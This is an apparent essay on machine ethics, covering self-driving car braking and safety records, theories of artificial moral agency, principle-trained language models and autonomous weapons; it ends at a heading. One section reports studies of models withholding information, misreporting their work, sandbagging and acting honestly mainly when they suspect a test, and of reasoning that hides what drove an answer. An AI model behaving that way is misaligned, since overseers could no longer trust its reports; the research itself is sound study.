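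| Speed | Who brakes | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Person | 21 m | 14 m | 35 m |
| 50 km/h | Machine | 3 m | 14 m | 17 m |
| 30 km/h | Person | 12.5 m | 5 m | 17.5 m |
| 30 km/h | Machine | 2 m | 5 m | 7 m |

If a child runs out 20 m ahead of a self-driving car doing 50 km/h, the car stops with about 3 m to spare. A human driver would hit the child at full speed, because the car would cover 21 m before the brakes came on. The self-driving car takes a little over two seconds to stop. A remote operator would need most of that time just to react, not counting video delay or time to think, so Formosa and Ryan are right that nobody can be consulted.

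In those two seconds, however, the car brakes, which it can do without weighing one person's life against another's. It has to choose between people only if it is too close to stop, can still steer, and has good reason to think that someone else is in the other path. Swerving also uses tyre grip that the car needs for braking, so if it swerves and still hits something, it will often do so at a higher speed. Etzioni and Etzioni call it "a grievous error" to base the ethics of these machines on extreme cases such as the trolley problem.

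Speed largely determines how often such a choice can arise. At 50 km/h the car cannot stop for anyone who appears less than 17 m ahead, while at 30 km/h that distance is 7 m. If the child appears 10 m ahead, the car hits the child at about 35 km/h if it was driving at 50 km/h, but stops in time if it was driving at 30 km/h. Some dilemmas will remain, but people decide how fast the car drives past a school long before any emergency, when they have time to think about it.

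In January 2026, a robotaxi run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Federal investigators wanted to know whether, before the emergency, the car had been driving cautiously enough for a street by a school at drop-off time.

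### What engineers built

Robotaxi companies use a looser envelope than the one Robbins described. They define an "operational design domain", which specifies the roads, weather and speeds in which a car may drive without a human driver. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on roads mapped in advance, so the software can compare what the sensors detect with the map. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers share these roads, so much remains unpredictable within the envelope.

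The company can also tighten the limits. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. At that point, federal records showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to the Arizona news report *Data*.

When a self-driving car meets something it can't handle, it slows down and stops, at the side of the road if possible. It may also contact a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers a question, such as which lane is open, while the car keeps control of the steering and braking. The assistant is no use in an emergency, but can help in the larger class of situations that designers failed to foresee and that leave time to wait. Passengers seem to tolerate cars that stop occasionally, despite Fabio Fossa's doubts about the appeal of machines that freeze. Hubbard (2026),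 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026.

Stopping can cause harm. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many Waymo cars sent requests for help at once that some stood in the road and blocked traffic. A much worse failure happened there in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over, its usual manoeuvre after a collision. California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers.

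The Cruise crash is good evidence that a sensible rule can fail in a situation its designers did not foresee, but much weaker evidence that the car needed moral reasoning. The software misclassified the collision and did not register that a person was under the car. With the same mistaken information, a car that reasoned perfectly about ethics would also have pulled over. The Cruise car needed accurate information about where the woman was, or a more cautious rule about moving after hitting someone.

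### The safety record

Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes that caused injury, a reduction of 82 per cent, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second percentage is based on a small number of crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

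In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police, while human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

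Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but that their total crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher. The Austin figure is probably based on few miles, because Waymo did not open its service there to the public until 2025.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
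|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Estimated human crashes in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 222 billion human-driven miles | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Study of insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |

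These comparisons have several limits. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out, covers cities where it hardly ever snows and does not adjust for the time of day. The company also applies a 32 per cent correction to the human injury figures because people don't report every crash, but the reduction would still be about three-quarters without it. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. This may make the injury figures look better, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, but it cannot explain the 93 per cent reduction Waymo reports in crashes that injure pedestrians.

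Some critics say the comparison is unfair because the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. They think the results mostly show that automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) partly answers this objection by explaining that the insurance study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars. But if the critics were right about braking, that would favour the safety approach, since an emergency brake does not reason about ethics.

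The engineer Phil Koopman, also quoted by Infobae, objects that aggregate safety figures can play down unusual cases and traffic jams. The complexity argument is about unusual cases, and a system with an excellent average could still handle some of them terribly, as Cruise's car did. Waymo has driven too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths alone. None of these studies records how often a car had to choose between people, or what it did.

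The record supports Formosa and Ryan's claim that keeping such cars off ordinary roads would do harm, at least in injuries, and it makes Robbins's stricter verdict look wrong for this kind of service. He assumed that we need to know a machine's inputs in advance to judge whether it is safe. Companies and regulators instead learned how safe the cars were by running them with safety drivers, then without them in small areas, and counting the crashes. They now have a fair idea of how often a car will hurt someone, though they still can't predict what it will do at a given junction.

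None of this made driverless cars inevitable. Officials in some of the largest American cities remain reluctant to allow Waymo, citing traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs.

### Who settles the choice between lives

Lawmakers can decide some of the remaining dilemmas beforehand, as Alejandro Rosas recommended. Germany has gone furthest. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. They put human life above animals and property, and forbid any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid setting one victim off against another, which follows a strong principle in German law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground.

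The commission was less definite about how the number of people harmed should count. It said that programming cars generally to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who don't. It also held that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation to be standardised or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way.

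Germany's 2021 statute on autonomous driving put part of this into law. It requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The statute doesn't expressly settle whether five people count for more than one, so it is unclear whether Formosa and Ryan's car, which swerves towards the smaller group, would be legal.

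An engineer can meet the rule about personal characteristics by leaving age and sex out of the crash calculation. The car may still need to recognise children, for example to slow down because they might run into the road. The engineer can write both rules without giving the car any concept of equal worth.

The German statute also allows the cars to operate only in areas that the authorities have approved, under a human "technical supervisor" who can switch them off. If a car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and suggest a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor therefore makes the decisions that can wait, and rules adopted beforehand govern the rest.

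Other jurisdictions have written less about crash choices. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles repeat the ban on weighing personal characteristics and add that the car must not put its occupants' lives above those of people outside. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The United States has no federal rule on whom a car should spare. Federal regulators require companies to report crashes, and states such as California issue permits for self-driving cars.

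The United Nations began with Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, a limit later raised to 130 km/h. A person must be ready to take over on request, and if nobody does, the car stops itself. These roads resemble Robbins's closed zone, except that human drivers may use them too. UN bodies have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that would require manufacturers to make a documented case that their systems are safe.

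For a time, public debate focused much more on whom the car should kill. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, collected about 40 million answers to crash dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents generally preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The German commission had already rejected favoring the young. The answers show what people would choose when they know who will die, but a car in an emergency has to act on uncertain estimates of where people are and what will happen to them.

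### Whether the rules amount to moral reasoning

No robotaxi company has shown that its cars reason from ethical principles, and the regulators described here don't require it. The software is proprietary, so outsiders can't be certain what it contains. But we can explain how the cars operate from what is publicly known about their limits, fallback stops and braking, without assuming that they reason ethically.

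Defenders of moral machines might answer that the software already does something similar under another name. A typical driving program generates many possible paths, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Engineers set a vastly higher penalty for hitting a person than for hitting a traffic cone, and a small one for braking sharply. Such a program can reach a decision that nobody wrote down, in a situation nobody foresaw. If the high penalty for hitting a person is an ethical principle, then the car contains and uses one, which is roughly how Rosas describes an explicit ethical agent.

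The words can be used that way, and Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit agents allows for such borderline cases, but the complexity argument still fails. The designers did not anticipate every situation, but they decided what matters and how much, and the car applies their decision to the facts. The car cannot evaluate whether those weights are right, but the engineers who chose them and the lawmakers who restricted the choice can be asked to.

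Allen and colleagues foresaw something like this in 2006. They thought engineers might treat ethics as a set of extra constraints, producing a "bounded morality" that works as long as a situation fits what the designers predicted. For many situations that don't fit, robotaxis have a rule to stop and ask for help. Some emergencies leave no time for that, and the car's response may then amount to a choice between people. That choice matters morally, but it follows from priorities people set beforehand, and people could improve those priorities without building a car that can think about them.

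The argument could regain some force as the cars spread to new conditions. At 110 km/h, on the same assumptions as before, a machine needs about 73 m to stop, and stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous. Snow lengthens the stopping distance and hides the lane markings. But freeways have hardly any pedestrians, and a company that isn't ready for freeways can keep its cars on slower roads, as Waymo did in May 2026.

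## Whether complex software can be a moral agent

Some philosophers argue that software can itself be a source of good and evil, and that the right kind of software is therefore already a moral agent, whether or not it can reason about ethics. When a driverless car hurts someone, most people ask what its engineers and operators did wrong, but these philosophers think that question is incomplete. If they are right, moral machines already exist and there is no need to predict them.

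Most later writers on the subject respond to Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Earlier writers had asked whether machines could have minds, feelings or free will. Floridi and Sanders set those questions aside and looked for a kind of moral agency that requires none of these, nor even responsibility. They called it "mind-less morality". Floridi later restated the account, with worked examples, in the chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

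### Levels of abstraction

People describe the same thing differently depending on what they want to know about it. In *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, Luthra (2018) gives the example of drums, where a drummer cares about timing and technique while a drum maker cares about materials and sound. Floridi and Sanders call a set of observed features a "level of abstraction", and want anyone describing a system to say which features the description includes.

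They think that some words, including "agent", have no exact meaning until someone fixes the level. Their model is Alan Turing, who avoided defining intelligence in general. He chose a setting, a typed conversation, and asked how well a computer would have to do in it. Floridi and Sanders choose a level at which adult humans come out as agents, since any sensible account must include them. Something is an agent at that level if it has three properties:

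- **Interactivity:** it and its surroundings act on each other, for example through input and output.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without anything outside prompting the change.
- **Adaptability:** its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

"Autonomy" here means far less than it did for Kant, since any internal change that isn't a direct reaction counts. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil.

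Floridi supports this with a thought experiment in which we watch two carers, H and W, through a security camera. Both respond to a hospital patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures as they learn. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but the camera doesn't show which. He concludes that anyone who can't tell which is which has to count both as moral agents.

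### A learning machine made of matchboxes

These criteria are easier to meet than they sound. Floridi illustrates them with MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses, which Donald Michie described in 1961. Each of its roughly 300 boxes stands for a position in which it is MENACE's turn, and each colour of bead stands for a square where it could play. A person opens the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays that square. If MENACE loses, the person leaves the drawn beads out of their boxes. If the game is tied, the person puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and if MENACE wins, with three more.

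Suppose a box starts with four red, four green and four blue beads, so each move has a one-in-three chance. If the person draws green and MENACE wins, the box will then hold seven green beads out of 15, and the chance of drawing green next time will rise to 47 per cent. If MENACE loses, the box will hold three green beads out of 11, and the chance will fall to 27 per cent. Over many games the losing moves disappear, until MENACE never loses.

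Whether MENACE is an agent depends on how much of this the observer can see. The table compares MENACE with a large weather simulation whose equations never change.

| System | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE | One game | Yes | Yes | No |
| MENACE | Many games, but not the boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MENACE | The games, the boxes and the rules | Yes | Yes | No |
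| Weather simulation | Many forecasts and the equations | Yes | Yes | No |

For someone who only watches many games, MENACE improves and so meets all three criteria for agency. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that it always follows the same rule of drawing a bead and then adding or removing some. Only the number of beads changes, and that is part of the machine's state. For this observer, MENACE isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent.

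A weather simulation that needs a supercomputer takes in measurements and works out the state of the atmosphere hour by hour, but its equations stay the same however badly yesterday's forecast turned out. It therefore isn't an agent at this level, although a few hundred matchboxes can be one at another level. Complexity isn't a criterion for agency in this account, so a small program that learns can qualify even though a vast one that doesn't learn fails.

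Luthra mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist and misogynist messages after the company let it learn from its surroundings. Today's language models are far more complex than Tay. But companies usually fix the numbers that govern a model's behaviour before releasing it, so an engineer who can see those numbers would call the model less adaptable than Tay was. A user who sees only the conversation might disagree, because the model picks up facts and preferences during it.

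Complexity can still matter indirectly. Floridi notes that most users can't read the code of the software they use, and he thinks a level of abstraction that hides the code is appropriate for them. At that level, a program that follows fixed rules can look as if it changes them. This appearance depends on what users can see, so on his account a program would stop being an agent for anyone who managed to read its code.

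### How software becomes good or evil

Floridi and Sanders judge a moral agent by a threshold. An observer chooses a function *f* of the observed features and a tolerance *t*. The agent is good if *f* never exceeds *t*, and evil if it does. For a spam filter, *f* might be the percentage of messages it misfiles. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a filter that misfiles 14 out of 2,000 messages (0.7 per cent) is good, and one that misfiles 30 (1.5 per cent) is evil. For a futuristic hospital thermostat, *f* would measure the gap between the patients' actual and desired well-being.

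The arithmetic is exact, but people have to set the tolerance by ethical judgement, as Floridi acknowledges. The filter plays no part in that decision. The function also counts a lost job offer the same as a lost newsletter unless somebody weights them differently, so it can miss what matters most. An engineer could use the same test to decide whether the filter was ready to sell, without mentioning good or evil.

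Floridi even suggests that a program like MENACE, used as the opponent in a computer game, behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable time to learn. He reasons that players who win too easily may stop buying the game. Most people would call such a program a disappointing product rather than unethical.

Some agents aren't moral agents. Luthra gives the example of AlphaGo. It learns and acts, but we assess it only by its moves. Its victory may have upset the world champion, but his feelings aren't among the observed features. If an observer included them, AlphaGo would become a moral agent without any change to the program.

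### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders don't blame a spam filter. They separate responsibility from accountability, which they use in an unusual sense. An agent is accountable for a good or evil event if it is the source of that event. It is also responsible only if it had the relevant intentions. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is accountable for the rescue but not responsible, because for the dog it was a game. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, since he tried to avoid doing so.

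Van Wynsberghe and Robbins drew the opposite conclusion from their example of a therapy dog, which they said has no moral role. Neither side thinks that dogs understand ethics or denies that they can do good. They disagree about whether doing good is enough to make something a moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders think their distinction is useful when a search for one guilty person may fail, because large teams write software, reuse parts from elsewhere and release programs that change as they run. People can deal with the software directly instead. Floridi proposes three sanctions: monitoring and modifying the software, cutting it off from the network, and deleting it without a backup. Luthra defends this approach, arguing that a user can suspend a bad filter at once and look for the people responsible afterwards.

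This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on calling the filter a moral agent. A carmaker can recall a model with faulty brakes before anyone knows which engineer made the mistake. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day and apologised for what Tay had written, so it both dealt with the software and accepted responsibility.

The definition is also too broad. The human immune system responds to its surroundings, changes state by itself and learns from infections. By these criteria it is a moral agent, and an evil one when it attacks the body in autoimmune disease, sometimes fatally. Floridi and Sanders could accept that result, but doctors would learn nothing from it. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) offers a better term, "moral factor", for something that affects how well or badly things turn out without being an agent. This seems the right description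 of a spam filter.

### Whether a description can settle the question

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, object that choosing a level of abstraction can't decide whether software is a moral agent. They draw on the same sociology of technology as Pinch and Bijker. They argue that people are debating how to understand computers, as they once debated the high-wheeled bicycle, and that being able to describe a computer as an agent doesn't show that it is one.

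Floridi denies that "anything goes", because people can compare levels by how much they explain and how well they fit the evidence. But then he needs a reason to prefer a level that leaves out mental states. He argues that nobody can observe another person's mind directly, so it is safer to go by behaviour. That is a fair point about method, but it doesn't make the example of the two carers work. If an observer across the street can't tell a forged banknote from a real one, the observer should look more closely rather than conclude that both are money. In the hospital, a closer look would show that a company had built one of the carers and could rewrite its instructions.

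Johnson and Miller also think that some descriptions of software are dangerous because they hide the people who make and use it. They want any account of responsibility to keep software "tethered" to those people. A Canadian case from 2024 illustrates their concern. Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about a refund, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Floridi and Sanders could fairly reply that they never meant a machine's accountability to cancel anyone's responsibility, but a company with money at stake has a strong incentive to treat it that way.

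In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use the method to argue against its inventors by comparing the user's level of abstraction with the designer's. A designer can see whether a program is able to rewrite the table of rules that controls it. If it isn't, they say, the program isn't a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They hold that the designer keeps a strong responsibility even if the program can rewrite the whole table. The law treats tiger owners in much the same way, because they chose to keep an animal whose behaviour they can't predict.

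### Moral entities that are not agents

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, had already explained what she thinks software lacks. On the standard philosophical account, behaviour counts as an action for which someone can be morally assessed only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that include an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
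3. The mental states cause and direct what the agent does.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson accepts that computers do well on every condition for moral agency except having the mental states. A program's internal workings can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, and the patient dies. Above all, the program lacks an intention to act, which she thinks comes from freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something reprehensible, and each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. According to Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intention to shoot.

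She calls computers "moral entities" and doesn't consider them morally neutral, because designers build purposes into them and users act on those purposes. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldier who laid it meant to kill that child, but their decisions explain why it was there and why it exploded.

Johnson then asks whether learning and complexity would make a difference. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns the most efficient way into each kind of machine. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it does this. She says their ignorance means only that they are engaging in "risky behavior". This is a good answer to the complexity argument. People who release something they can't predict have more to answer for, and the program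 doesn't become an agent merely because they don't understand it.

Her further claim, that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents, is harder to defend, because she admits that we have no way of knowing whether a machine's unpredictability could be like human freedom in the way that matters. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt that such machines are moral agents, but it can't show that they never could be.

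The fact that people make computers doesn't rule them out as moral agents either. Parents deliberately shape their children's values, and the children still become responsible adults. Johnson could answer that the adults form their own intentions, but then the argument depends on whether a machine could do the same, not on who made it. Many philosophers also think that people can be free even if everything they do has a prior cause. On this compatibilist view, someone acts freely if she can recognise reasons and respond to them. Whether a machine could do that is an open question, and complexity alone wouldn't show that it could.

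### Consciousness and the functionalist reply

The philosopher Kenneth Himma (2009) argues in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* that a moral agent must be conscious, meaning able to have experiences such as pain. A moral agent has to choose freely and know right from wrong, and he thinks both abilities require consciousness. He doesn't rule out a conscious computer, so he leaves open the possibility of an artificial moral agent.

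Himma's requirement that moral agents be conscious is most plausible for punishment. Deleting a program may protect the public, but if the program feels nothing, it can't suffer from the deletion or dread it. It is less clear that making moral judgements requires having experiences. It seems likely that a being that had never felt anything could learn that people avoid pain but not why pain matters. However, this is an intuition about a mind very different from ours, and we have had no opportunity to test it.

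Functionalists reply that a mental state is whatever does a certain job. A belief, for example, represents how things are and combines with desires to guide behaviour. If that is all a belief is, a machine could have one, whatever it was made of. Someone can agree with functionalists that a machine could have a mind and still reject Floridi and Sanders's claim that a moral agent doesn't need one.

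*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (Christian List, 2021) compares AI systems with companies and states. We hold a company responsible when it can judge what it ought to do and control whether it does it, even though the company has no feelings beyond those of its staff. List thinks an AI system could in principle meet similar conditions. This is a serious difficulty for Himma, but the comparison isn't perfect, because a company has directors who can feel ashamed or go to prison.

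Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer intent, and sometimes make it up, to assign blame or decide whether a transaction has legal effect. They say that courts dealing with contracts, accidents, companies and crimes have never used the word simply to report what was in someone's head. Gervais and Nay extend this approach to AI systems, although they agree that such systems "lack minds in any conventional sense". That may be a good way to run a legal system, but attributing an intention to software in order to enforce a contract doesn't show that the software deserves blame when things go wrong.

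Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, suggest setting the metaphysical question aside and asking how far we should include machines in practices such as blaming others and holding them responsible. This makes the dispute more useful to policymakers, because people can weigh the effects of blaming a machine without first agreeing on whether it is conscious. One likely effect is that people would blame its makers less.

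These defences allow for artificial moral agents but imply that complexity alone is not enough to produce them. On both List's view and the compatibilist one, a system would need particular abilities, such as judging what it ought to do and acting on that judgement, and even an enormously complex system could lack both.

### Language models trained on written principles

Language models are the most likely candidates for moral agency so far, at least in the abilities that functionalists care about. Explicit ethical agents are machines that use ethical considerations to decide what to do. In 2019, Alan Winfield knew of none outside the laboratory. Since then, AI companies have trained language models on written principles and sold the models to the public.

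Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method called Constitutional AI in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle, and revises it. The company then trains the model on the revised answers. It also has a model compare pairs of answers using the principles, and uses those comparisons for further training. The principles have shaped the finished model, but it doesn't necessarily consult them when it answers a user. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer document for its models, which gives reasons for the values the company wants them to have and adds a short list of absolute prohibitions.

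A model trained with deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024, better fits the definition of an explicit ethical agent. OpenAI trains the model to recall the relevant parts of its written safety rules and reason through them in text before it answers. The model can therefore apply a general principle to a request that nobody foresaw, which is close to what Alejandro Rosas required of an explicit agent.

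Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried this method on dishonest behaviour (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deceiving people and acting covertly. They then ran 26 evaluations in which the models could withhold information, misreport what they had done or deliberately underperform. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

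This is good evidence that training on principles can change what a model does as well as what it says about ethics. But the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that they were probably being tested, and they acted covertly less often when they recognised a test. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to tests, much as a person who has learned to be honest without coming to value honesty may be honest only when she thinks someone is watching.

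It is also hard to know whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These weren't moral questions, but the result means that a model, like a person, can cite a principle when something else has determined its answer.

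Winfield's statement was reasonable in 2019 but is probably out of date. Models trained by deliberative alignment seem to represent ethical considerations and use them, if imperfectly, when deciding whether to help with a request. They don't have to be conscious or responsible to reach Moor's explicit level. Anyone who thinks "using" a principle requires understanding why it matters will still put today's models at the implicit level.

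Allen, Wallach and Smit were partly right to expect that engineers would need something like moral competence in their machines once they could no longer foresee every situation. Chatbot developers face this problem in an extreme form because users can type anything. A company can't write a rule for each request, so it writes general principles and trains a model to apply them. But the companies chose to sell a product with unlimited inputs, and they could have sold narrower products that needed fewer principles. They also use ordinary safety measures around their models, such as filters that block dangerous material.

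### What good moral answers show

People now rate the moral advice of language models highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 501 Americans compared moral explanations by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with explanations other Americans had written, and preferred the model's. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to *The Ethicist*, philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. They judged the advice of GPT-4o, a newer model, to be slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

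The study shows that the models can write moral advice that the American public finds convincing, which matters because many people will follow it. But the study measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it was right. Readers may have favored clear and sympathetic prose, and may have marked down a columnist for writing to be interesting.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When a rule conflicted with the better outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for inaction.

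A second study, with 474 participants, replicated this result and also found that most models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. For example, a model might answer "no" both when a doctor asks whether to continue a treatment and when she asks whether to stop it, so rewording the question would reverse its advice. The human participants didn't show this tendency. A third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from the website Reddit, found the same biases in the models. The researchers then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

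The reversal suggests that the models in that study were responding partly to the form of the question. Someone who had weighed the reasons for continuing the treatment would give the same advice whichever way the doctor asked. This is a good reason not to infer moral judgement from a single impressive answer. But inconsistency doesn't prove that something isn't a moral agent, because people also show omission bias and are inconsistent in other ways. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may do better.

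A language model may answer a moral question correctly because it has recognised the morally relevant facts or because it has imitated similar text from its training. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind call the difficulty of telling these apart the "facsimile problem". They want researchers to test for competence, which means getting the answer right for the right reasons, by using unfamiliar cases in which imitation would produce the wrong answer. In one such case, a man donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. A model that relied on surface similarities might condemn this as incest, whereas a competent one would see that it isn't and discuss what it might mean for the family.

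Such tests could show that a model understands moral questions well enough to give reliable advice. They couldn't show on their own that it was a moral agent, because giving advice is different from acting on it. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared ethics professors with other academics on matters such as giving to charity, eating meat and answering students' emails. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these questions, but overall they behaved no better. We still consider them moral agents, and we hold them responsible because they could have acted on what they knew and have to live with what they did.

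As far as anyone can tell, a language model doesn't have to live with the consequences of what it does. If it gives a patient terrible advice, the company that released it can retrain or withdraw it, but will have to explain to the patient's family why it released the model. A better model would make this less likely to happen, but the company would still have to do the explaining if it did.

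## Autonomous weapons and the claim that they cannot be stopped

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without a person approving each attack. Someone still sends it out and switches it on, but A News explains that this person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose operator picks the target and fires isn't autonomous in this sense, even if it flies itself.

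The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made one of the best-known arguments that autonomous weapons cannot be stopped. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), they argued that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably arrive, though in small steps, and that a treaty against them would fail.

### How the weapons would arrive

Anderson and Waxman describe a gradual process. An air force automates take-off and landing, then navigation, then the search for targets, because each change protects its crews or makes the aircraft work better. The pilot moves to the ground and later supervises several aircraft at once. A person still decides when to fire, but an enemy can jam the radio link, so that the aircraft has to fire without permission or turn back, and combat may become too fast for a person to follow. A government that insists on human approval then worries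 about losing to one that doesn't. Nobody ever decides to build an autonomous weapon, so there is no obvious place to draw the line in a treaty.

They expected a ban to fail because the states with the most to gain would refuse to join or would cheat, and because civilian products use much of the same technology. They also thought a ban might be wrong, since weapons that aimed more carefully than soldiers would spare civilians. They advised holding the new weapons to the existing laws of war and working out standards while the technology was still taking shape. This advice is more moderate than the claim that we ought to build whatever is coming.

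The argument from speed is sound for some weapons. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 14 km away, and the missile is flying at 700 metres a second, it will arrive in 20 seconds. Since about 1980, navies have therefore used guns that track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. But these guns fire at missiles over open water and the crew can switch them off, so they already work within the kind of envelope that Robbins recommends. Speed is a much weaker reason to let a machine choose people on foot as targets, because they move far more slowly than missiles.

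Jamming is a serious problem in Ukraine. According to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), some drones there let software take over for the final approach. Both armies also fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. The operator steers through the fibre, which no radio signal can block. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but engineers can evidently respond to jamming without handing over the decision to fire.

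The difficulty of drawing a line is less serious than it looks. Autonomy comes in degrees, but so does drunkenness, and legislators still set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers. In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Such texts can be vague, but it is now hard to argue that a treaty is impossible because the weapons can't be defined. Rivalry is the strongest part of Anderson and Waxman's argument, because a state can't easily tell from outside whether a rival's drone needs human permission to attack.

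### Arkin's ethical governor

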